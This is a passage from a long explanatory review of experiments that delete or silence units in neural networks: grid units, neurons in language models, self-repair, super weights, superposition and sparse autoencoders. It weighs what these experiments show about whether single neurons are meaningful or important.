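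They sorted the units into 18 clusters by their activity maps and found three clusters, with 604 units in total, whose joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Most of these units were active in parallel stripes across the floor. A striped pattern repeats along one direction, so a position within its cycle corresponds to a point on a circle. Two sets of stripes at different angles give two circles, and each pair of points, one from each circle, corresponds to one point on a torus.

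The team then compared the 604 toroidal units with the 604 that had the highest grid scores. The groups shared 56 units, fewer than the 89 expected by chance. Deleting units with high grid scores increased the network's error about as much as deleting random ones, while deleting toroidal units increased the error much faster. After 200 toroidal units were deleted, the torus had broken up and the network could barely path integrate.

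This comparison is fairer than many because Schøyen and colleagues selected both groups by their activity rather than by the damage caused by deleting them. The grid units may still do something useful. When the team deleted them, the error hardly grew from step to step, whereas errors in path integration should accumulate. The team suggested that the grid units help turn the network's estimate into place-cell activity. Two small clusters of units active near the walls also mattered, but the team did not study them further.

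According to Dorrell and Whittington, Chu and colleagues (2025) have since explained why such networks rely on striped units. The network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with a separate set of units. It then builds the grid units from the striped ones because its training target rewards grid patterns.

The brain seems to work differently. In the leading biological model, grid cells that respond only to movement in one direction shift activity from each grid cell to its neighbour, and connections inferred from recordings match this arrangement. The grid cells of a module also form a torus themselves. In mice, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but not other position-sensitive cells, and made the animals worse at path integration. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about rats, although it is good evidence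 about Sorscher's network.

### Neurons in game-playing agents

DeepMind also found highly selective neurons in agents trained for much more complicated tasks. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Capture the Flag from the pixels on the screen. In this game, two teams try to steal each other's flag. To find out what information about the game the agents encoded, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could answer yes-or-no questions about it from an agent's internal activity.

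The activity of some single neurons was almost enough on its own to answer questions about the state of the game. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and the researchers likened it to the concept cells found in people. Early in training, after about 45,000 games, this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games one neuron carried it. Ranadive and colleagues found roughly the opposite in most of their image classifiers, where selectivity peaked in the first epoch and then fell.

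As with the Jennifer Aniston neuron, this evidence comes only from recordings, so it doesn't show whether the agent would play worse without the flag neuron.

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2020), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues studied mainly populations of units. They trained a network to control a simulated rat's body in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and tapping a ball twice with the right timing. Some of the network's activity reflected the strategy for the current task, and some reflected the body's movements in much the same way across tasks. Much of the structure they found was in the joint activity of many units, as in the brain recordings of the 2010s.

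### Grid units and class-selective units

DeepMind's experiments on the agent and on image classifiers differed in almost every respect, so their results may not conflict, although they appear to. In the classifiers, deleting class-selective units did no more damage than deleting other units.

| | Image classifiers (Morcos and colleagues) | Agent (Banino and colleagues) | Path integrator (Schøyen and colleagues) |
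|---|---|---|---|
| Task | name the object | return to a hidden goal | track position |
| Selective for | one class | a triangular pattern of places | a triangular pattern of places |
| Units silenced | one at a time | 64 of 256 together | growing numbers of 4,096 |
| Measure of damage | loss over all images | goals reached | error in position |
| Selective units did | no more damage than others | more damage than others | about as much as random units |

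The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they measure selectivity. In a navigation task, the closest equivalent of a class-selective unit is a place cell, which is active at one location. A grid unit is active at many locations and helps to distinguish all of them, so it is more like the snow detector that a classifier uses for many kinds of scene. Such shared features also mattered in image networks. The agent's result is therefore evidence that selectivity for a useful feature can predict a unit's importance, which the 2018 study had left open.

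The number of units silenced at once also matters, because duplicates can hide the loss of a single unit. Nobody silenced the agent's grid-like units one at a time, and each would quite possibly have looked dispensable, particularly after training with random silencing.

But group size can't explain why the path integrator's grid units were no more important than random ones, since Schøyen's team also deleted them in large groups. The more likely explanation is how the rest of the network used them. DeepMind silenced the grid-like units in a stored memory of the goal, which a second network used to choose a direction, but not in the network that tracked position. The two results are compatible if grid-like units help an agent find its way to a goal and other units do the path integration. Testing this would require silencing the same units in both places in the same agent.

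## Deleting neurons in language models

OpenAI's sentiment neuron is the best-known interpretable unit in a language model, but its discoverers did not delete it. Researchers have since deleted single neurons, groups of neurons and whole layers from language models. These studies differ in the property of the text they examine, such as sentiment or grammar, and in how they rank neurons.

### The sentiment neuron

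OpenAI's network processed a review one character at a time, and a separate classifier used the network's final activations to predict whether the review was favourable. Using four collections of reviews, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier.

| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
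|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the neuron, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three collections and rose by 0.1 on the fourth. The rise amounts to about one review in 900, so it is weak evidence that the neuron reduced accuracy. On the first collection, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one using only the sentiment neuron. Although the neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying sentiment, classification is almost as accurate without it because other units carry much of the same information.

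However, the language model stayed intact, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the neuron to predict the next character. The network was also recurrent, so the other units' final activations could depend on the sentiment neuron's activations earlier in the review.

### Neurons for grammar

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, deleted neurons from the model itself. They trained small recurrent networks to translate between English and French and from German to English, and ranked the neurons in two ways. For the first, they trained a simple classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the neurons' activations, and put the neurons with the largest classifier weights at the top. The second ranking ignored grammar and put a neuron near the top if its activity correlated strongly with that of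 some neuron in another network trained for the same task on different data.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Deleting the top 50 neurons in the second ranking (2.5 percent of the total) lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Deleting the neurons most useful for predicting grammar lowered the score more than deleting the bottom of the second ranking, but less than deleting the top. This comparison didn't include random neurons, so it doesn't show that grammar neurons matter more than average.

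The two studies deleted different numbers of neurons and measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained their classifier after each deletion. Dalvi's group tested the effect of retraining on their English part-of-speech classifier, which was 93.5 percent accurate when it used all the neurons of a translation network.

| Neurons kept | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
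|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Retraining shrank the gap between the best and worst neurons from 54 points to 8.5. Deleting the sentiment neuron would probably have looked much more damaging if Donnelly and Roegiest had kept their original classifier. The accuracies in the last column are less impressive than they look, because labeling every word with its most common part of speech is already 91.6 percent accurate.

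### Readable and used

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks of this kind. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied two early transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, which represent each word in each layer with 768 activations. They ranked these neurons by how much they revealed about attributes such as tense, number and gender. Two of their three rankings came from classifiers, and the third used the difference in a neuron's mean activation between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

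The researchers then tested whether the model used the top-ranked neurons. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of M-BERT to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the words the model produced. When deletions did cause errors, the model produced punctuation or common words such as "and", and seldom the same word with a different tense or gender.

So they tried shifting the neurons instead:

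new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the other value − mean for the current value).

For a masculine Spanish word, the method shifts each chosen neuron towards its average value for feminine words. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 changed 49 percent of the words, and for 37 percent of all the words, only the gender changed. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed 1 percent of the words and never changed only the gender.

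The classifier-based method whose top few neurons were best for reading an attribute was generally the worst at finding neurons that changed it. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but isn't the same.

Part of this difference may come from the method. The third ranking did best in the shifting test on M-BERT, but it picks the neurons with the largest differences between means, which are the ones the formula moves furthest. The multiplier α was also as high as 8 for the top neuron, which takes that neuron far outside its normal range. Deleting neurons can't by itself show whether the model ignores the information in them or also has it elsewhere. Such duplication was especially likely here because the word the model had to produce was already in its input.

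### The Hydra effect

In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos warned, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that researchers too often assumed, without testing it, that a property of a single neuron mattered to the network's behaviour. DeepMind researchers found that deleting neurons, which seemed the natural test, can be misleading in language models, for reasons unrelated to how the experimenter ranks the neurons.

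In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model converts the final total into a score for every possible next word. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier words through several separate "heads", and a small network called an MLP, which contains the neurons. Any of these parts can raise a word's score directly, by adding to the total, or indirectly, by changing what later parts compute. A part's direct effect is the change in the score when a researcher deletes it but holds every later part at its original value. An ordinary deletion lets the later parts change too, so it measures the total effect.

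*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played. They deleted one layer's attention or MLP at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because deleting a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

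An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose four contributions add up to the score for "baseball".

| Contribution to the score | Intact model | Early attention layer deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention layer | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Late MLP layer | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The early layer contributes 3 points, so removing it would lower the score to 1.5 if the later layers didn't compensate. But the later attention layer adds 1.2 points more than before, and the late MLP layer subtracts 0.9 less. The score therefore falls by only 0.9, so an experimenter who looks only at the output would conclude that the early layer contributes less than a third of what it actually does.

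McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation. In one example, deleting the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. Late MLP layers often lowered the score of the model's preferred word, but lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that word was deleted. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

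The two kinds have different implications for the early layer's normal role. In the example, the late MLP layer cancels 0.9 of the early layer's 3 points even in the intact model, so the early layer's net contribution is 2.1 points. The measured effect of deleting the early layer correctly excludes those 0.9 points. But it also excludes the 1.2 points that the later attention layer supplies only after the deletion, so it understates the early layer's role.

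Self-repair differs from having duplicate units in an image network, which carry the same information before the deletion and don't change after it. When a duplicate unit is deleted, the drop in the score equals that unit's contribution, even if the network's answer stays the same. Self-repair makes the score misleading too, so the experimenter has to compare the contributions of the later parts before and after the deletion.

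It isn't clear why language models repair themselves after a deletion. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, but DeepMind's model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues also related their findings to the 2018 study of image classifiers, arguing that measuring the total effect of a deletion isn't enough, and that networks are more likely to withstand the deletion of their more important parts. If so, a deletion having little effect would be weaker evidence that the deleted part is unimportant. But they didn't look for self-repair in image classifiers, and they deleted whole attention or MLP layers, not single neurons.

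### Smaller deletions, and layers that cancel each other

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect with smaller deletions and ordinary text. They deleted single attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 and small Pythia models, and defined

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from word to word, from almost none to enough to raise the score above where it was before the deletion.

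Part of the effect arose because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. If a score is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, deleting the head leaves 9.5. If the division magnifies that by 2 percent, the new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but stressed that the figure is rough. Setting a head to zero changes the size of the stream most, which is another reason to be wary of zero as the constant.

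They also traced some of the compensation to individual neurons. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when one head was deleted, the last-layer neuron that compensated most on a given prompt often made up for a tenth of the head's contribution. These neurons had often been cancelling part of the head's output, and they cancelled less once the head was gone. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. Recordings could easily miss such a neuron's role, because it responds to the output of other parts of the model, which may not match any describable feature of the text.

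Cancellation is also common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the outputs of neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to partly cancel the output of the one before it. The average cosine was about −0.2, so when the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back, most strongly in early layers.

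This correction developed during training, and it reversed some directions almost completely while reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a word and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they didn't test this directly. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, but Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in that model, so self-repair doesn't depend on the pattern.

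### Deletions that break the whole model

At the other extreme, removing a single weight can ruin a language model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights whose removal increased perplexity a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on question sets to the level of guessing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a rise from 10 to 10,000 means it can hardly predict text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports similar collapses in all 21 models tested. In a model with 72 billion parameters, silencing three neurons was enough to cause one. The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in that model. This must be a broader count than usual, since a 32-layer model can have fewer than half a million neurons in its MLP layers.

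These parts don't seem to be selective for any meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe a few activations that can be 100,000 times larger than the others and stay almost the same whatever the input, so their selectivity is close to zero. Setting four of them to zero made LLaMA2-7B collapse. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar result in models that process both images and text. In one comparison, the same four neurons were critical whatever kind of object the images showed, while deleting randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

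In one sense this is an extreme version of the 2018 result, because the most important units are among the least selective. But it is also an extreme case of the bias from setting units to zero, since fixing these units at their mean activations should do far less damage.

These constant, massive activations help produce attention sinks, a pattern in which many attention heads put most of their attention on the first word or symbol of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that preventing the activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B made the sinks disappear. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress the massive ones without making the model worse at predicting text. Like the face units that Miao and Dobs deleted, massive activations are therefore essential to a particular trained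 network but not to the task.

Super weights may not exist in every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed them in two OLMo models, but removing the largest weights from two other models had no effect. Those two models could still have super weights elsewhere, since a super weight doesn't have to be among a model's largest weights.

### Language units in recent models

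Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of non-words. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this "localiser" to language models and deleted the units that most strongly distinguished sentences from non-words. The models became significantly worse at language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), a follow-up on models with up to 90 billion parameters.

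This looks like the positive relationship between selectivity and importance that the 2018 study failed to find. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the localiser may have selected outlier neurons, whose deletion would impair everything the model does. Deleting the same number of random units only weakly controls for this, because a random 1 percent of the units will usually miss a handful of critical ones. A better test is whether the damage is limited to language.

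Experiments on grammar also found that how consistently units responded to a rule did not predict how much the model depended on them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to find the 1 percent of units that responded most to a grammatical rule. The same units responded to new sentences that tested the same rule. Deleting them lowered accuracy at picking the correct sentence by 20.9 percent in a Gemma model and 12.7 percent in a Mistral model, the two largest effects. But accuracy did not fall more for rules whose units responded more consistently.

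In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), silencing 5,228 grammar-related neurons, or 1.1 percent of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2 percent of the time. This is a large effect, but a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error, since either a noun or an adjective can correctly follow "the".

The best recent evidence that damage can be specific comes from comparing two languages. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports deletions of Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. Deleting the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but deleting the English neurons didn't reliably hurt English more. One possible reason is that almost any deletion does more damage to Chinese. If so, this would exaggerate the effect of the Chinese neurons and hide that of the English ones. Adding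 the two differences cancels such a bias:

(damage to Chinese − damage to English, Chinese neurons deleted) + (damage to English − damage to Chinese, English neurons deleted).

The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the damage depended on which language's neurons were deleted. Outlier neurons whose deletion harms all languages equally could not produce this result.

The researchers chose which neurons to delete by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 and the error rises by 0.1 for each unit that the activation falls, setting it to zero should raise the error by about 0.2. This method therefore selects neurons whose deletion is already predicted to raise the error. The researchers contrast it with ranking neurons by how strongly they respond to a language. The two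 rankings differ because a neuron can be highly active for Chinese without the model depending on it to predict Chinese text.

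## Theory and decomposition: is the neuron the right unit of analysis?

Most of the experiments so far deleted neurons, one at a time or in groups, because a neuron is the obvious part of a network to delete. There are three reasons to doubt that it is also the right part to study. Neurons that respond selectively may not be very important to how the network works. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits it. And the features a network uses, such as fur or wheels, may not correspond to individual neurons, so a researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still not have found the features.

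It is easy to confuse whether a neuron has a single meaning, whether the network depends on it, and whether a feature is represented by one neuron or several. A neuron that is active only for cats but has outgoing weights of zero has a clear meaning but no effect on the network's output. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars has no single meaning, but the network may need it to recognise either. If one neuron carries the sum of a cat signal and a dog signal, and another carries their difference, neither has a single meaning, but the network still represents both features as combinations of the two neurons.

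The 2018 study tested only whether selective neurons matter. Morcos and colleagues defined a "single direction" broadly enough to include any weighted combination of units, but they deleted only single units when comparing selectivity with the damage caused by deletion. They also didn't examine what their unselective units responded to. A unit with a low class selectivity index could detect wheels, a single feature that several classes share, or it could respond to both wheels and dog snouts.

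### Random directions

The doubt about whether features line up with neurons is older than the DeepMind work. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of describing a unit by the images that activate it most. For each unit i, that method looks for the image x that maximises

φ(x) · eᵢ,

where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product is just unit i's activation. They replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, which gives a random mixture of all the units. The images that most activated the mixtures seemed to have as much in common as the images that most activated single units. In an MNIST network, for instance, one random mixture picked out digits with a rounded top stroke. They concluded that the layer as a whole, and not its individual units, carries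 the meaning. (One of the authors, Ilya Sutskever, later helped to discover the sentiment neuron.)

The evidence for this was a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Bau's group later got a different answer by counting matches with human concepts, which fell sharply when they rotated a layer at random. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) suggests why the two methods disagree. The images that most activated one mixture of units looked very consistently like heads, but over the whole image collection the mixture matched heads less well than the best single unit. As with the monarch butterfly unit, the top few images were a weak test of what the mixture responded to overall.

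Beating random directions is a low bar, though. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions to study.

### Feature visualisation and circuits

Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and then at OpenAI, were the most determined defenders of studying neurons. They were also among the first to describe clearly what is wrong with the neuron as a unit of analysis.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, four months before the DeepMind study. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. The resulting picture contains only things that drive the neuron, whereas photographs also contain things that tend to appear alongside them. One picture may show only one of the things a neuron responds to, so they generated several and added a term to the calculation that favored differences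 between them. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, this produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. They wrote that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described hidden neurons that seemed to combine different kinds of image, including one whose picture was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

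On 6 March 2018, about two weeks before DeepMind's blog post, Olah and Satyanarayan conceded in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the earlier work had not connected neurons to what the network does in practice. Their new tools could show, for example, that a neuron had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

DeepMind's warning about relying on selective units, or on a unit's ideal input, doesn't directly challenge Olah's group, because the two groups were asking different questions. DeepMind compared how much neurons matter, not what any particular neuron does. A floppy-ear neuron can contribute to "Labrador" in just the way Olah and Satyanarayan describe and still be no more important than the average neuron, so understanding a handful of neurons well can't show that such neurons matter more than others.

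Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the fullest case for studying single neurons. They proposed that the basic elements of a network are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, and that a direction is often a single neuron. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can read as small algorithms. Their best example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Visualisations of these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that activated them strongly, and the neurons also responded to artificial images of curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activity fell as activity rose in the neuron for the next angle. The incoming weights were arranged in the shape of a curve, and neurons in later layers used the output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also wrote weights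 by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

This is much better evidence than a page of striking pictures, and it makes it unlikely that the group was wrong about the curve neurons. The broader claim, that most neurons or other directions are understandable, rested on what the group called thousands of hours of study, which is harder for others to check.

The main obstacle, according to the same essay, is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated inputs. Its example is the GoogLeNet neuron from 2017, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualisation showed whiskers in some pictures and shiny bonnets in others, so the neuron was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can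 interpret separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a case where the network itself seemed to mix unrelated features. One layer contained a neuron that detected cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals.

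Neurons in language models seem harder to interpret. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7 percent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Some of the other neurons may have a simple meaning that GPT-4's short description missed, but the figure is so low that better descriptions alone probably wouldn't explain most of them.

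### A call for testable claims

Leavitt and Morcos responded to the work on single neurons in their 2020 paper on falsifiable interpretability. They argued that a compelling picture of a neuron encourages people to assume, without checking, that the picture is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

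They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how the first assumption can fail. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random static. The single most probable image under that kind of noise is a plain grey square, so a search for the neuron's ideal input may produce one, although nearly all the images that activate the neuron look like static. Researchers have since built networks in which the visualisation of a neuron shows an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

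As a remedy, they proposed making hypotheses falsifiable. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" can't be falsified because "foundation" is undefined. "Feature-selective neurons exist" can be, but finding some tells us little. It is better to predict that deleting these neurons lowers accuracy. They recommended a more specific prediction, that deleting curve-detecting neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This can be tested against the alternative hypothesis that deleting combinations of neurons that represent curves might lower accuracy more.

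The 2018 experiment would not have met this standard, partly because it had no rival prediction about combinations of neurons. By then, Leavitt and Morcos had improved on it with their selectivity penalty, which led them to suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be misleading.

I think that conclusion is fair for class selectivity but goes too far if applied to single neurons in general. The curve neurons are selective for a feature, not a class, and the penalty experiments didn't directly restrict selectivity for features. Olah and colleagues also wanted falsifiable claims, and pointed out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

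### Three features in two neurons

By 2022 Olah had moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he and his colleagues turned the guess about cars and dogs into a theory. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define superposition as the representation of more features than there are dimensions (here, neurons), by giving the features overlapping directions. The smallest example with an interesting shape has three features and two neurons. Treat the two activations as a point on a flat sheet, and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

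A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When feature B is present, neuron 1 outputs −0.5 and neuron 2 outputs 0.87. (The neurons in this model can be negative.) To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's arrow, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero:

readout = max(0, activation₁ × arrow₁ + activation₂ × arrow₂).

The readout for feature B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The sums for A and C are both −0.5, so the cut-off at zero sets their readouts to 0. This removes the interference, and the network recovers each of the three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time.

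| Feature present | Readouts for A, B, C | With neuron 2 deleted | With neuron 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

Deleting neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. Deleting neuron 1 removes A and weakens B and C, which remain easy to tell apart.

The arrangement gives wrong readouts when features occur together. If A and B are both present, each readout is only 0.5, and if all three features are present, the arrows cancel and every readout is zero. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that are usually absent. If the three features occur independently, two or more coincide in 0.7 percent of cases when each is present 5 percent of the time, and in half of cases when each is present half of the time.

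Small networks behaved as this reasoning suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the cut-off at zero, networks never used superposition.

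In a version where neuron activations could not be negative, some neurons carried one feature and others, called polysemantic neurons, carried several, often in the same network. More neurons were polysemantic when features were rarer. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main results. These results all come from networks whose features the experimenters had invented, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

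Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, which requires more features than neurons. If one neuron encodes the sum of a cat signal and a dog signal, and another encodes their difference, both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features for two neurons.

### What superposition explains about deletion

The example shows why deleting a neuron can have puzzling effects. One deletion damages several unrelated features by different amounts and may leave another intact. It also removes the interference the neuron caused, which might be why Zhou and colleagues found that each deletion slightly improved performance on a few classes with no obvious connection to the neuron.

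It is less clear that superposition explains the main result of 2018, because it allows more selective neurons to matter either more or less, without predicting which. If A, B and C are three equally common classes and the network guesses when readouts tie, deleting neuron 1 leaves it 78 percent accurate, and deleting neuron 2 leaves it 67 percent accurate. If we shift the activations until none is negative, neuron 1 has a class selectivity index of 1 and neuron 2 has an index of 0.6, so the more selective neuron matters less, as in DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network. If we then reverse the sign of neuron 1 in all three arrows, the readouts and the accuracy after each deletion stay the same, but neuron 1's index drops to 0.33, so the more selective neuron now matters more.

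Superposition also doesn't explain why deleting one neuron usually has so little effect. If a feature is spread equally across 100 neurons, deleting one of them lowers the feature's readout from 1 to 0.99. The drop is small because the feature is spread out, and it would be just as small in a layer with 100 features and 100 neurons, which has no superposition. Packing in extra features should, if anything, leave a layer with less spare capacity. Duplicate units and self-repair are separate explanations for the small effect.

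One finding from the toy networks weighs against DeepMind's suggestion that selective units might be unnecessary. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute with the features, the most important features tended to get their own neurons. If real networks do the same, neurons with a single meaning should matter more than average. The 2018 study can't rule this out, because it measured selectivity for classes. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that units matching a human concept well were important to many classes, which is consistent with that prediction.

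### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions. The most popular method has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the learned directions, and the f's, which can't be negative, say how much of each is present. Training adjusts both to minimise

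squared error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The second term is necessary because there are more directions than neurons, so many different sums give the same activations. In the example with three arrows, (−0.5, 0.87) is one unit of B, but because the three arrows add up to zero, it is also one unit of A, two of B and one of C. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

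Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Olah's reaction, recorded in *What are polysemantic neurons*, was that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem". In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two of its Gemma 2 language models, so that outside researchers could use the method without having to train their own.

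Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that anyone looking for directions in a finished network would not know how many to look for, and this turned out to be a serious problem. Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss. They also broke single features into others. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders from different random starting weights on the same activations of a Llama model, and only about 30 percent of the features recurred. If the features were the network's basic elements, one would expect them to depend less on the autoencoder's size and starting weights.

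The most influential doubts about sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported disappointing results from using them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team had hoped that a classifier using the autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar kinds of request better, because it would rely on the concepts the model really uses. Instead, it did worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw activations. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought them useful for exploring a model.

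The linear classifier that won that comparison also uses a direction, a weighted combination of all the activations, so its win isn't evidence in favour of neurons. Finding that direction required labelled examples, which is possible only for a concept the researcher already has in mind. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find concepts nobody thought to look for, and the test of harmful requests didn't measure that.

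### Neurons again

Some researchers have since gone back to neurons, and one approach is to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand. OpenAI announced such models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains that training forces the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. The researchers could then remove everything a simple task didn't need and study the small circuit that was left. Korznikov's sparse transformer has the same aim but limits how many neurons can be active at once. Both methods require training a new model, so neither explains the models people already use.

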